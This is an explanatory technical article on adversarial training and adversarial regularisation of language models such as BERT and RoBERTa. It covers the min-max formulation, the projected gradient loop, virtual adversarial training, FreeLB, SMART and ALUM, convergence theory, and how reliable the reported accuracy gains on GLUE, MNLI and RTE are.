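# Adversarial training and adversarial regularisation of language models: what they improve and where the gains fail

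## What does it mean to train a language model against an adversary?

Adversarial training fits a machine learning model to inputs altered slightly to make it fail. A search chooses each alteration to increase the current model's error as much as possible, the model trains on the altered input, and the process repeats. Adversarial regularisation, a related method, keeps ordinary training and adds a penalty based on how much such an alteration changes the model's output. In both methods, the "adversary" is usually a calculation rather than a person.

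Researchers first developed both methods for image classifiers, in response to pictures that looked normal to people but that networks badly misclassified. Language researchers adopted the methods within a few years and found that models trained this way often scored better on ordinary, unaltered text as well. Better scores on such text don't necessarily mean that a model resists attack, and much of the literature is about whether the two occur together.

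### One sentence inside a model

A model might have to label a one-sentence film review, "The film was surprisingly good", as positive or negative. Software first cuts the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Film" probably stays whole, while "surprisingly" may become "surprising" and "ly". The model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016) used 256 numbers per word for film reviews. The rest of the model applies a long series of multiplications and additions to the review's embeddings to produce two probabilities, say 0.9 for positive and 0.1 for negative.

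The loss measures how bad the model's answer is. Classifiers commonly use the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.1 gives 2.30, so a confident mistake produces a much larger loss than a hesitant one.

Training lowers the loss in small steps. For each adjustable number in the model (the parameters, together written θ), software computes a slope, which is how fast the loss would rise if that number rose a little. The full list of slopes is the gradient. Training moves each parameter slightly against its slope to bring the loss down, and repeats this over many examples. Most methods in this field apply the same calculation to the input. With the parameters held fixed, the slopes for the embedding of "good" give the direction in which to push that embedding to make the answer worse.

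Most language models are pretrained on a large body of unlabelled text before they learn a specific task, such as classifying film reviews. *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes this procedure for BERT, the Google model used in much of this research. It selects 15% of the tokens, hides most of those, and trains the model to predict the originals. The model is then fine-tuned, which means training it further on a smaller set of labelled examples for the task. Researchers can add an adversary at either stage, though most have done so in fine-tuning.

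### From the average case to the worst case

Zuo, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Regularization as Stackelberg Game*, write ordinary training as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \ell\big(f(x_i,\theta),\,y_i\big)$$

The goal is to find the parameters θ that make the average loss over the n training examples as small as possible. For the i-th example, xᵢ is the input (for text, the embeddings of its tokens), yᵢ is the right answer, f(xᵢ, θ) is the model's output, and ℓ is the loss. Σ adds up the losses over all the examples, and dividing by n gives the average.

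This formula does not cover inputs that are close to a training example but not identical to it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) studied such inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a network classified correctly and used optimisation to find a very small change to the pixels that would produce a different label. This worked on every network and every image they tried, and people could hardly see the changes. When heavy random noise made handwritten digits barely readable to people, the network still classified 51% of them correctly, but it classified none of the deliberately altered digits correctly. The team called the altered images "adversarial examples". A sizeable share of them were also misclassified by networks with a different design or different training data, so the weakness was not specific to one network.

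Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple reason why tiny changes to an input can fool a model. Suppose a model only multiplies each of its d inputs by a weight and adds up the products. If every input shifts by a tiny amount ε in whichever direction lowers the score, the score falls by ε × m × d, where m is the average size of a weight. Each shift is too small to notice, but the effects add up across the many pixels in a picture. With 784 pixels, weights of average size 0.5 and shifts of 0.01, the score falls by 3.9, enough to take a simple two-way classifier from 88% confidence in the right answer down to 13%. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out.

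Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the same attack to work. Their fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image once and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. This made adversarial examples quick enough to compute that new ones could be generated throughout training. On handwritten digits, adversarial training cut a network's error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the test used the same attack as the training. In an earlier experiment, it had also cut the error on unaltered digits from 0.94% to 0.84%, a difference of about ten images in a test set of 10,000.

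Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the practice its standard mathematical statement, a type of problem that they trace back to the statistician Abraham Wald. In the notation used above it reads

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(f(x_i+\delta_i,\theta),\,y_i\big)$$

The formula means finding the parameters that make the average loss as small as possible when every input has first received the worst change allowed. The symbol δᵢ (delta) is the perturbation, a list of numbers that the adversary adds to the input xᵢ. The double bars mean "the size of", and ε (epsilon) is the largest size allowed. Size can mean the biggest single entry in the list, which caps the change to each pixel separately, or the straight-line length of the whole list, which lets the adversary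 concentrate the change in a few entries. The inner "max" is the attack and the outer "min" is the training. Many versions keep the ordinary loss alongside the worst-case one; Goodfellow and colleagues weighted the two equally.

According to Mądry and colleagues, the advantage of this formula is its guarantee that if the worst-case loss on an example is small, no allowed perturbation of that example causes the model to make an error. The guarantee covers only perturbations within the bound, and it requires the true maximum, which gradient methods only approximate. The formula also keeps the label yᵢ fixed, which assumes that no perturbation within the bound changes the right answer. This assumption is easy to accept for a faint change to a photograph, but much less so for a change of wording.

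### Why text needs a detour

A digital image commonly stores each pixel's brightness in 256 steps, so an attacker can change a pixel by one step without anyone noticing, and the result is still an image. Words can't be changed by such small amounts. To a computer, a word in its rawest form is a long row of zeros with a single 1 at the word's place in the vocabulary, and changing the 1 to 0.99 produces a row that doesn't represent any word. *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2022) uses the word "robust" as an example. An attacker can change one of its letters or replace it with a near-synonym, but neither edit is guaranteed to increase the loss.

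A word-substitution attack replaces words with near-synonyms until the classifier makes a mistake. For example, "surprisingly good" might become "unexpectedly decent". The result is real text that an attacker could type. But a ten-word sentence with five candidate replacements for each word has 6¹⁰ versions, or about 60 million, counting the option to keep each original word, so practical attacks have to use heuristics rather than try them all. Some replacements also change the meaning so that the original label is wrong, and the model then trains on an error.

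The other way is to perturb the words' embeddings instead of the words themselves. Embeddings are vectors of real numbers, so the gradient gives a direction that increases the model's loss. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow computed the gradient of the correct label's log-probability and moved the embeddings a distance ε in the opposite direction. Perturbing embeddings is much faster than substituting words. When Altinisik and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on film reviews, ordinary training took 79 minutes, training with perturbed embeddings took about 160, and training with word substitutions took roughly 1,500 or more.

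A perturbed embedding generally lies between word embeddings and matches no actual word. Someone who can only type text cannot submit such an input, so Miyato and colleagues wrote that their method was "no longer intended as a defense against an adversary". They proposed it purely as a regulariser, a way to stop a model from fitting chance patterns in its training set. Because the perturbation size ε is fixed, a model could make the perturbations negligible by letting all its embeddings grow very large, so they rescaled the embeddings to prevent this.

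Their main test was IMDB, which Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset* page describes as strongly positive or negative film reviews, with 25,000 for training and 25,000 for testing. Adversarial training reduced the test error from 7.39% to 6.21%, or about 300 fewer mistakes. Random perturbations of the embeddings, with the same labelled reviews, reduced it only to 7.20%, so most of the gain came from choosing the damaging direction rather than from adding noise. Adversarial training also moved "bad" from the third-nearest neighbour of "good" in the embeddings to the nineteenth. The two words were presumably so close in the ordinary model because they fit the same places in a sentence.

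Later work on text mostly kept to this aim. *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) again compares methods by their error on unperturbed IMDB reviews, reporting 6.08% for its own method and 6.12% for its predecessor. In 2020 Liu and colleagues noted that research on adversarial training for language typically assessed its effect on generalisation. Zuo and colleagues stated that the goal in language processing is accuracy on unperturbed test data. They added that generalisation is a different concept from robustness, which readers might assume is the goal because "adversarial" sounds like a security term.

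### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

Clean accuracy on familiar data is the simplest measurement. Researchers hold back part of the dataset from training, run the model on those examples without altering them, and report the percentage it answers correctly.

Accuracy on data from elsewhere is also the percentage of correct answers, but on test examples from a different source than the training data. For example, a model fine-tuned on film reviews might be tested on restaurant reviews from Yelp. These reviews differ from the training data, but nobody designed them to cause errors. The difference is usually called distribution shift. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, list adversarial training among the remedies for it and find that such remedies have worked to varying degrees in different domains.

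To measure a model's resistance to attack, researchers run an attack program against the finished model and count how often it produces a wrong answer. Altinisik and colleagues divide the number of successful attacks by the number of samples to get the attack success rate; a lower rate means a more resistant model. For a large generative model, success means an unwanted reply instead of a wrong label. The rate means little without the name of the attack. Against the same BERT model, fine-tuned on short film reviews, one word-substitution program succeeded 33.8% of the time and another 82.1%. Other researchers report accuracy under attack. Liu and colleagues cite a BERT model that scored 95.6% on ordinary Yelp reviews and 6.8% on attacked ones, so high accuracy on ordinary text is not evidence of resistance.

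Clean accuracy, accuracy on a different dataset and resistance to attack can change separately even within one experiment, so whether a model has improved depends on which one is measured. When Altinisik and colleagues applied a form of adversarial regularisation to BERT on short film reviews, clean accuracy rose from 85.3% to 86.5%, but accuracy on Yelp fell from 87.1% to 81.8%. The attack success rate, averaged over four attacks, hardly changed, going from 62.0% to 61.5%.

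### The test sets

Besides IMDB, four collections appear often in this literature. One of them, *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), combines nine English sentence-understanding tasks, including classifying the sentiment of film reviews. Its training sets range from 634 to about 393,000 examples.

The largest of the nine is MNLI, a set of 433,000 sentence pairs introduced in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017). The model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither, a task known as natural language inference. The sentences come from ten genres, only five of which appear in the training data, so MNLI has a "matched" test on those five and a "mismatched" test on the other five.

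*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, which tests whether models use a shortcut in the same task by assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made of its words. "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor", but models trained on MNLI mostly answered that it did. On cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, they usually scored below 10%, while guessing would give 50%.

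MNLI's new genres and HANS both differ from the training data, but HANS is a much harder test. Williams and colleagues found that ESIM, a network from before BERT, scored 72.3% on the MNLI genres it was trained on and 72.1% on the new ones. McCoy and colleagues found that its accuracy was close to zero on the HANS cases where the shortcut fails.

*XNLI* (Conneau, Lample and colleagues, 2018) extends natural language inference to 15 languages, with 7,500 development and test pairs in each. It is designed for models that train in one language and are tested in the others. Professional translators translated the pairs from English, and each translation kept its English label. XNLI therefore tests a change of language but, as Conneau and colleagues acknowledge, leaves out the cultural differences found in text originally written in those languages.

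## How does the alternating min-max game work, step by step?

*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) treats the min-max formula as a game between two players. The adversary picks a perturbation for every training example, and the defender picks the model's parameters. The adversary's payoff is the average loss on the perturbed examples, and the defender's payoff is minus that loss. The game is therefore zero-sum, meaning that any gain for one player is an equal loss for the other.

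The two players are gradient calculations on the same network. One changes the input to increase the loss, and the other changes the parameters to reduce it. In a deep network, neither optimum can be computed directly, so training alternates between the two in small steps, a method usually called alternating gradient descent and ascent.

### The loop

For each batch of training examples, the software runs through the same routine:

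1. Draw a random starting perturbation δ⁰. It is usually tiny. Zuo and colleagues drew each entry from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.0001 or 0.00001.
2. Hold the parameters θ fixed, compute the gradient g of the objective with respect to δ, and move δ along it.
3. If δ is now larger than ε, bring it back to the nearest perturbation of the allowed size.
4. Do steps 2 and 3 K times in all.
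5. Hold δ fixed, compute the gradient of the training objective with respect to θ, and move θ a small step against it.

Steps 2 and 3 together are

$$\delta^{k}=\Pi_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big(\delta^{k-1}+\eta\,g^{k-1}\big),\qquad k=1,\dots,K$$

where η is the step size and Π is the projection back into the "ε-ball", the set of all perturbations no larger than ε. If size means straight-line length (the ℓ2 norm), projection shrinks an oversized δ until its length is exactly ε. If size means the biggest single entry (the ℓ∞ norm), it cuts every entry off at ε or −ε. The whole inner search is called projected gradient ascent, though most papers write PGD, for projected gradient descent, since climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative. The fast gradient sign method amounts to one such step of full size ε.

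Implementations differ in how they use g. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) divides g by its length, so every step covers the same distance however steep the loss is. For images, Mądry and colleagues keep only the sign of each entry. They also start the search only once per batch, because each example gets a new random start on the next pass over the data anyway.

Step 5 of the standard loop treats δ as a constant, although the δ found by the search depends on θ. Zuo and colleagues' leader-follower version accounts for this dependence.

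### Two objectives

The loop can climb either of two quantities. The first is the loss on the true label at the perturbed input, ℓ(f(x + δ, θ), y), as in the min-max formula of Mądry and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues use this form for language models. The second is a penalty on how far the model's output moves, added to the ordinary loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell\big(f(x_i,\theta),y_i\big)+\alpha\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x_i,\theta)\,\|\,f(x_i+\delta_i,\theta)\big)\Big]$$

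*Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method and named it virtual adversarial training. It is the standard form of adversarial regularisation, and α weights the penalty. The game is still zero-sum, because the ordinary loss does not depend on δ and adding it to the adversary's payoff would not change the search.

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another:

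$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

P is the model's probability distribution for the original input, and Q is its distribution for the perturbed one. The divergence is zero when the two match and positive otherwise. For example, it is 0.037 if the probabilities for a film review move from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.2, and 0.226 if they move to 0.6 and 0.4.

The penalty uses the model's own output on the original input as a "virtual" label in place of the true label y, so unlabelled examples can contribute to training. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) tested this on handwritten digits, with 100 labelled images and the remaining training images unlabelled. The test error was 1.36%, compared with 6.81% when random perturbations replaced the worst-case ones.

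The penalty doesn't use the label, which also helps when labels are unreliable. In BERT's pretraining, the label is the word behind a mask, but often several other words would fit the sentence equally well. Liu and colleagues found that the penalty worked better than the true-label objective in general, and especially where labels might be noisy in this way.

A regression with one input variable shows how the penalty affects a model. Ordinary least squares fits the slope Σxy/Σx². For a fixed perturbation δ and α = 1, Altinisik and colleagues derive the slope under the penalty as Σxy/Σ(x² + δ²). The larger denominator pulls the slope towards zero, so the output changes less when the input changes. A model that gave the same answer to every input would have zero penalty but would be useless, and the ordinary loss prevents this.

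### One round by hand

A logistic classifier with two inputs is small enough to work through on paper. It computes a score w·x and gives the label +1 a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−w·x)). The margin is the score multiplied by the true label (+1 or −1), so it is positive when the classifier is right. The loss is log(1 + e^(−margin)).

In this example, w = (2, −1), x = (0.6, 0.2) and the true label is +1. The margin is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.2 = 1.0, the probability of the right label is 0.731, and the loss is 0.313. The adversary may add to x any δ of straight-line length up to ε = 0.3.

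Every uphill step in this example points directly against w, because the score falls fastest in that direction. The table shows the search with steps of length 0.2 from a random start of (0.1, 0.1), which is far larger than anyone would use in practice.

| Stage | δ | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | (0, 0) | 1.000 | 0.313 |
| Random start | (0.100, 0.100) | 1.100 | 0.287 |
| After 1 step | (−0.079, 0.189) | 0.653 | 0.419 |
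| After 2 steps | (−0.204, 0.220) | 0.372 | 0.524 |
| After 3 steps | (−0.233, 0.189) | 0.345 | 0.535 |
| Exact worst case | (−0.268, 0.134) | 0.329 | 0.542 |

The random start makes the example slightly easier to classify. The first step reverses that, and the second would increase the length of δ to 0.38, so projection shrinks it back to 0.3. Later steps move δ along the edge of the ball towards the worst point. For a linear classifier, a formula gives that point directly: δ = −ε × w/‖w‖ when the label is +1, which lowers the margin by ε × ‖w‖, or 0.3 × 2.236 = 0.671.

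The model now updates its weights. The exact worst-case perturbed input is (0.332, 0.334), and the classifier gives the right label a probability of 0.582. The gradient of the loss with respect to w is −(1 − 0.582) times the perturbed input, or about (−0.139, −0.140). A descent step of size 0.5 changes w to roughly (2.07, −0.93). The adversary then searches again against the new weights and can lower the margin only to 0.375, compared with 0.329 before the update. An ordinary training step of the same size, on the unperturbed input, would have left the worst-case margin at 0.365. One round therefore gains little, but training repeats it many thousands of times.

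Under virtual adversarial training, the same δ moves the probabilities from (0.731, 0.269) to (0.582, 0.418), and the KL penalty is

$$0.731\log\frac{0.731}{0.582}+0.269\log\frac{0.269}{0.418}\approx 0.048$$

With α = 1, the training objective for this example is about 0.362 (the sum of 0.313 and 0.048, which are rounded), compared with 0.542 under the true-label objective.

### Random starts and leaked labels

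The search could begin at δ = 0 with the true-label loss, as the fast gradient sign method does, but not with the divergence penalty. The divergence is never negative and is zero at δ = 0, so the unperturbed input is a minimum, where the gradient is zero. A small random shift gives the search a nonzero gradient to follow.

Miyato and colleagues worked out what happens next. Close to the bottom of the valley,

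$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta$$

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which records how sharply the valley curves in each direction. The worst small perturbation points along the direction of sharpest curvature. Finding it exactly would mean computing H, which is far too large for a real network. But the gradient a tiny distance from the bottom, along a random direction d, is proportional to H times d, and multiplying by H stretches whatever part of d lies along the sharpest direction more than the rest. Repeating the step brings d closer and closer to that direction. In their tests one repetition was enough. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, test error with 4,000 labelled images was 14.18% with one repetition, 14.19% with two and 14.25% with four.

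In the logistic example, lowering the score as far as ε allows gives a penalty of 0.048, and raising it as far as ε allows gives 0.040. The penalty rises in both directions, so gradient ascent keeps moving in the direction of its random start and sometimes reaches only the smaller maximum.

The true-label search has no such ambiguity, and this creates a problem called label leakage. In the linear case, the search always returns −ε × w/‖w‖ for examples labelled +1 and the opposite for examples labelled −1. Balcan and colleagues point out, for the ℓ∞ version, that every example in a class gets the same perturbation. The perturbation therefore reveals the label, and a flexible enough model can learn to recognise the perturbation instead of learning to withstand it.

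Mądry and colleagues saw this in a wide image network that they trained on one-step perturbations. It correctly classified 90.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 95.1% of images altered by the one-step attack, even though an attack should make images harder to classify. When they attacked the network with several smaller steps, its accuracy fell to 0%. When they instead trained the network against the multi-step search, its accuracy was 87.3% on ordinary images and 45.8% under a 20-step attack, so a more varied search removes much of the problem. A smaller ε also removes much of it, because one step then lands close to where several would.

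For language, Zuo and colleagues use leakage to explain why the penalty tends to beat the true-label objective on clean data. They compared true-label training with SMART, a fine-tuning method built around the penalty, on three small translation datasets. SMART scored 31.5, 35.5 and 38.9 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, and true-label training scored 31.0, 34.8 and 38.8. The explanation is plausible, since the direction of the penalty's search depends on its random start and not on the label. But the comparison is weak evidence for it, because the gaps are small and SMART also limits how far the parameters move at each update, which could account for some of the difference.

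### What the settings do, and what they cost

The bound ε sets how far from each training example the model has to behave well. If ε is too small, the method is close to ordinary training. If it is too large, the original label may no longer be correct for the perturbed input, and the model fits the unperturbed data poorly. Zuo and colleagues found that SMART's translation scores fell consistently as they raised ε from 0.01 to 0.5.

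Values of ε from different papers are hard to compare because they depend on the scale of the embeddings and on the norm. Liu and colleagues limited each entry of the perturbation to 0.00001 in pretraining, while Zuo and colleagues limited the perturbation's total length to 1.0 when fine-tuning BERT.

The weight α sets how much a stable output counts relative to a correct one. For small perturbations, changing α has nearly the same effect as changing ε, because Miyato and colleagues show that the penalty's strength is proportional to α × ε². In the logistic example, halving ε to 0.15 cuts the penalty to about a quarter, from 0.048 to 0.012. Miyato and colleagues therefore fixed α at 1 and tuned only ε. Liu and colleagues also used 1 for fine-tuning, but 10 for pretraining, where the masked words are less reliable as labels.

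The norm determines the shape of the ball. An ℓ∞ bound lets every entry move by the full ε at once. In the logistic example, this allows δ = (−0.3, 0.3), which reduces the margin to 0.1 instead of 0.329. The difference grows with the number of entries. For an embedding of 256 numbers, an ℓ∞ bound allows perturbations 16 times as long as an ℓ2 bound with the same ε. After tuning ε for each norm, Zuo and colleagues got very similar results with both, but the ℓ2 version worked over a wider range of ε.

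A larger K makes the search for the worst case more thorough, but the returns often diminish. In the table, going from two steps to three lowers the margin by only 0.027. More steps can also do harm. In *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) replaced the multi-step search with a one-step search for the first 20 of 120 passes over CIFAR-10, and the final network resisted attack better. They suggest that very hard examples early in training interfere with learning basic features. In language work, where the aim is usually clean accuracy, K is rarely more than two or three. Zuo and colleagues say that a small K keeps the adversary from becoming too strong.

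Computation time is the other reason to keep K small. Each inner step needs one forward pass to compute the output and one backward pass to compute the gradient. An ordinary update needs only one of each, so with the true-label objective, an update with K inner steps needs K + 1 backward passes. Zhu and colleagues say that a search strong enough to give high robustness adds "an order of magnitude" to the training time. FreeLB saves some of that time by reusing parameter gradients from the inner passes.

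Miyato and colleagues count K + 2 backward passes for the penalty, because they compute its gradient separately from that of the ordinary loss. Liu and colleagues combine those two passes. With K = 1, they need one more backward pass and two more forward passes than ordinary training, and they describe each step as taking about 1.5 times longer. Their control experiment suggests that this means more than double the time. They could run 1.6 million ordinary steps in roughly the time of 500,000 ordinary and 500,000 adversarial ones, so an adversarial step took about 2.2 times as long as an ordinary one.

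### When do the alternating steps converge?

Theory supports the alternating method in one case, when the inner problem is strongly concave, meaning that the loss forms a single rounded peak within the ε-ball as δ varies. Gradient ascent will then find the peak, and the peak shifts smoothly when θ changes. Danskin's theorem, a result from the 1960s, shows that if the worst δ is unique and the loss is smooth, the gradient of the worst-case loss is the ordinary gradient computed at that δ. This is why step 5 of the loop can treat δ as a constant.

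Wang and colleagues turned this into a guarantee for the whole loop. They measure the inner search's remaining error by a number c, which is how much more loss the slope at the current δ still promises within the ball. If the inner problem is strongly concave, the loss is smooth, and every search gets its error down to c or less, then after T outer steps

$$\text{average of }\|\nabla L(\theta)\|^2\ \le\ \frac{A}{\sqrt{T}}+B\,c$$

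where L is the worst-case loss and A and B are constants. The first term shrinks as training goes on. The second does not, and B is larger when the peak is flatter. If the search is exact, c is zero and the gradient of the worst-case loss shrinks towards zero. Even then the guarantee is only that training approaches a stationary point, where the worst-case loss is locally flat, and there may be better parameters elsewhere.

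Deep networks don't satisfy the concavity condition, since their loss can have many separate peaks inside one ε-ball. Even the logistic example fails it, because the true-label loss curves upwards along δ and the penalty has two peaks. That example is solvable only because a formula gives the answer. The search in a deep network is also inexact, since a few gradient steps may stop short of the nearest peak and don't show whether a higher one exists.

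Mądry and colleagues argued that this matters less than it seems. They ran the search from 100,000 random starts around each of several images. The peaks it found were far apart, in nearly perpendicular directions, but had almost the same loss, so it made little difference which one the search reached. They acknowledged that a much higher, isolated peak could still exist. Their tests were on images, so showing the same for word embeddings would need a separate experiment.

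The update can also fail when several perturbations are equally bad. Mądry and colleagues stated, as a corollary of Danskin's theorem, that the gradient at any one of them gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, found a counterexample in which that direction raises the worst-case loss, however small the step. Suppose that two perturbations both produce a loss of 1.0. An update against the first might lower its loss to 0.5 but raise the other's to 1.1, so the worst-case loss rises from 1.0 to 1.1. The original proof showed that moving along the gradient raises the worst-case loss and inferred that moving the opposite way must lower it. That inference holds where the worst-case loss is smooth, but the loss can have a kink where perturbations tie, and there both directions can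 raise it. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) makes the same point for language models, that a step that makes a model less sensitive to one adversarial example may make it more sensitive to others.

Latorre and colleagues proposed combining the gradients from several perturbations, and on CIFAR-10 this raised robustness faster early in training. But the standard loop still did better for one common type of network, and they say current theory can't explain why.

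Exact searches do not guarantee convergence either. Balcan and colleagues proved this for a linear classifier when the model and the adversary both make their best possible move every round. The cause is weak features, whose average differs between the classes by less than the adversary can shift it. Suppose a feature averages 0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other, and ε is 0.3. The adversary moves the averages to −0.2 and 0.2. The model refits to the shifted data and reverses the sign of its weight on that feature, and the adversary then reverses its perturbation. This cycle can repeat forever, and with enough weak features the weights never converge.

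The same game has an equilibrium, a pair of moves that neither player can improve on alone, but alternating best moves doesn't lead to it. At that equilibrium, the model gives the weak features no weight. Real training takes small steps instead of refitting from scratch each round, which may dampen the flipping, but the proof does not cover that case. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) question the zero-sum formulation itself in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*. They note that algorithms based on it have not produced enough robustness and suffer from "robust overfitting", in which resistance to attack on new data gets worse as training continues.

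In practice the loop usually makes progress anyway. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily throughout training on both of their image datasets. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply to an inexact search, but reports that the method works well, at least against the type of perturbation used in training.

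## How much does it improve accuracy on ordinary test data, and why?

Adversarial training raised the accuracy of BERT-sized models by about one percentage point on some large English datasets and by several points on some small ones. Stronger models usually gained less. The adversarial perturbations may not have caused these gains, because some later experiments got similar gains from random noise. Each of the usual explanations also conflicts with some results.

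### The main methods

The standard loop updates the model only on the last of its K perturbations. FreeLB, the method of Zhu and colleagues, also uses the perturbations found along the way. A backward pass that computes the gradient for δ can also compute the gradient for the parameters at almost no extra cost. FreeLB averages the parameter gradients from K passes and then makes one update:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\tau\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\nabla_{\theta}\,\ell\big(f(x+\delta^{k},\theta),\,y\big)$$

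where τ sets the size of the update. This amounts to training on a batch K times as large, in which each example appears with K perturbations. The first is random, and the later ones are usually more damaging. The model therefore has to give the right answer at several distances from each example, which Zhu and colleagues expected to help it generalise.

Dropout switches off a random part of the network on every pass to limit overfitting, so successive inner steps of the search attack slightly different networks. FreeLB avoids this by keeping the same part switched off throughout each search. Zhu and colleagues tested this on RoBERTa-large, a model of the same type as BERT with about three times as many parameters as BERT-base and ten times as much pretraining text. On CoLA, a task about whether sentences are grammatical, ordinary fine-tuning scored 67.6 and FreeLB scored 71.1. FreeLB scored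 69.3 without the fixed dropout, so about half of the gain depended on keeping dropout fixed.

On the GLUE test sets, FreeLB raised BERT-base's overall score from 78.3 to 79.4. The score is an average over nine tasks, and two of them, CoLA and RTE, account for about two-thirds of the rise. RTE is a natural language inference task with only 2,500 training pairs. FreeLB raised RoBERTa-large's overall score only from 88.5 to 88.8, and both figures come from combining the predictions of several models.

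*SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) used the divergence penalty instead of the true-label loss, summing the Kullback–Leibler divergence in both directions and taking one inner step. It also keeps each update small with a proximal term, which penalises differences between the model's outputs on unperturbed training examples and those of a running average of its earlier versions. This term is meant to stop a few thousand fine-tuning examples from overwriting what the model learned in pretraining.

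Liu and colleagues moved the penalty into pretraining and called the method ALUM. They added it in the second half of BERT-base's pretraining and then fine-tuned the model in the ordinary way. On SQuAD, where a model answers questions by picking out words from a passage, its score rose from 88.5 to 90.8. A control model trained without the penalty for about the same total time scored 89.6, so nearly half of the gain came from extra computation. On MNLI, the original model scored 84.5%, the control 85.0% and the ALUM model 85.8%.

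RoBERTa-large was harder to improve because it had already trained on so much text. Another 100,000 ordinary pretraining steps raised its MNLI accuracy only from 90.2% to 90.3%, while the same number of steps with the penalty raised it to 90.9%. Using SMART for fine-tuning as well gave a further small gain, raising test accuracy on SNLI, another natural language inference dataset, from 93.0% with ALUM alone to 93.4%.

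The table compares the methods on a large task and a small one. The first row gives results on the test set, and the other rows give results on development sets, which are held-out examples that researchers also use to choose settings.

| Method and model | MNLI (393,000 training pairs) | RTE (2,500 training pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| FreeLB, BERT-base | 84.6 → 85.7 | 66.4 → 70.1 |
| SMART, BERT-base | 84.5 → 85.6 | 63.5 → 71.2 |
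| FreeLB, RoBERTa-large | 90.2 → 90.6 | 86.6 → 88.1 |
| SMART, RoBERTa-large | 90.2 → 91.1 | 86.6 → 92.0 |
| ALUM, RoBERTa-large | 90.2 → 90.9 | 86.6 → 87.3 |

RTE and MNLI differ in more than size, but Jiang and colleagues also varied the amount of training data within one task. They fine-tuned MT-DNN, a BERT model already trained on several tasks together, on different fractions of SNLI with and without SMART. SMART added 0.6 points with 549 training pairs, 0.8 with about 5,500, 0.3 with about 55,000 and 0.1 with all 549,000. One would expect this if the penalty mainly limits overfitting. But a small dataset doesn't guarantee a gain. On MRPC, a paraphrase task with 3,700 training pairs, FreeLB lowered BERT-base's test accuracy from 84.8% to 83.5%.

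### How firm are the numbers?

The largest gains are on some of the smallest test sets. RTE's development set has 277 sentence pairs, so each pair changes accuracy by 0.36 points. SMART's 7.7-point gain for BERT means about 21 more pairs classified correctly, and FreeLB's gain for RoBERTa means between four and seven more, depending on the baseline. Scores also depend on the random seed, which sets the order of the training data and the starting values of any new parameters. Zhu and colleagues ran each method with five seeds, and the RTE scores from ordinary fine-tuning had a standard deviation of 1.7 points. On another small task, one of their five runs with standard adversarial training failed to converge.

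Choosing models on the development set and then reporting their scores on it also inflates results. Liu and colleagues picked their best fine-tuned model this way. SMART's RoBERTa model scored 92.0% on RTE's development set but 87.9% on its test set, where an ensemble of ordinary RoBERTa models had scored 88.2%. An ensemble has an advantage over a single model, so this doesn't show that SMART had no effect, but its 5.4-point lead on the development set probably overstates the benefit.

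The measured gain also depends on the baseline. On the development set of CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, FreeLB scored 78.8%. That is 1.2 points above the 77.6% Zhu and colleagues got when they ran ordinary fine-tuning themselves, but 0.4 points above the published figure of 78.4%. On the test set, FreeLB's single model scored 72.2% and the published baseline 72.1%.

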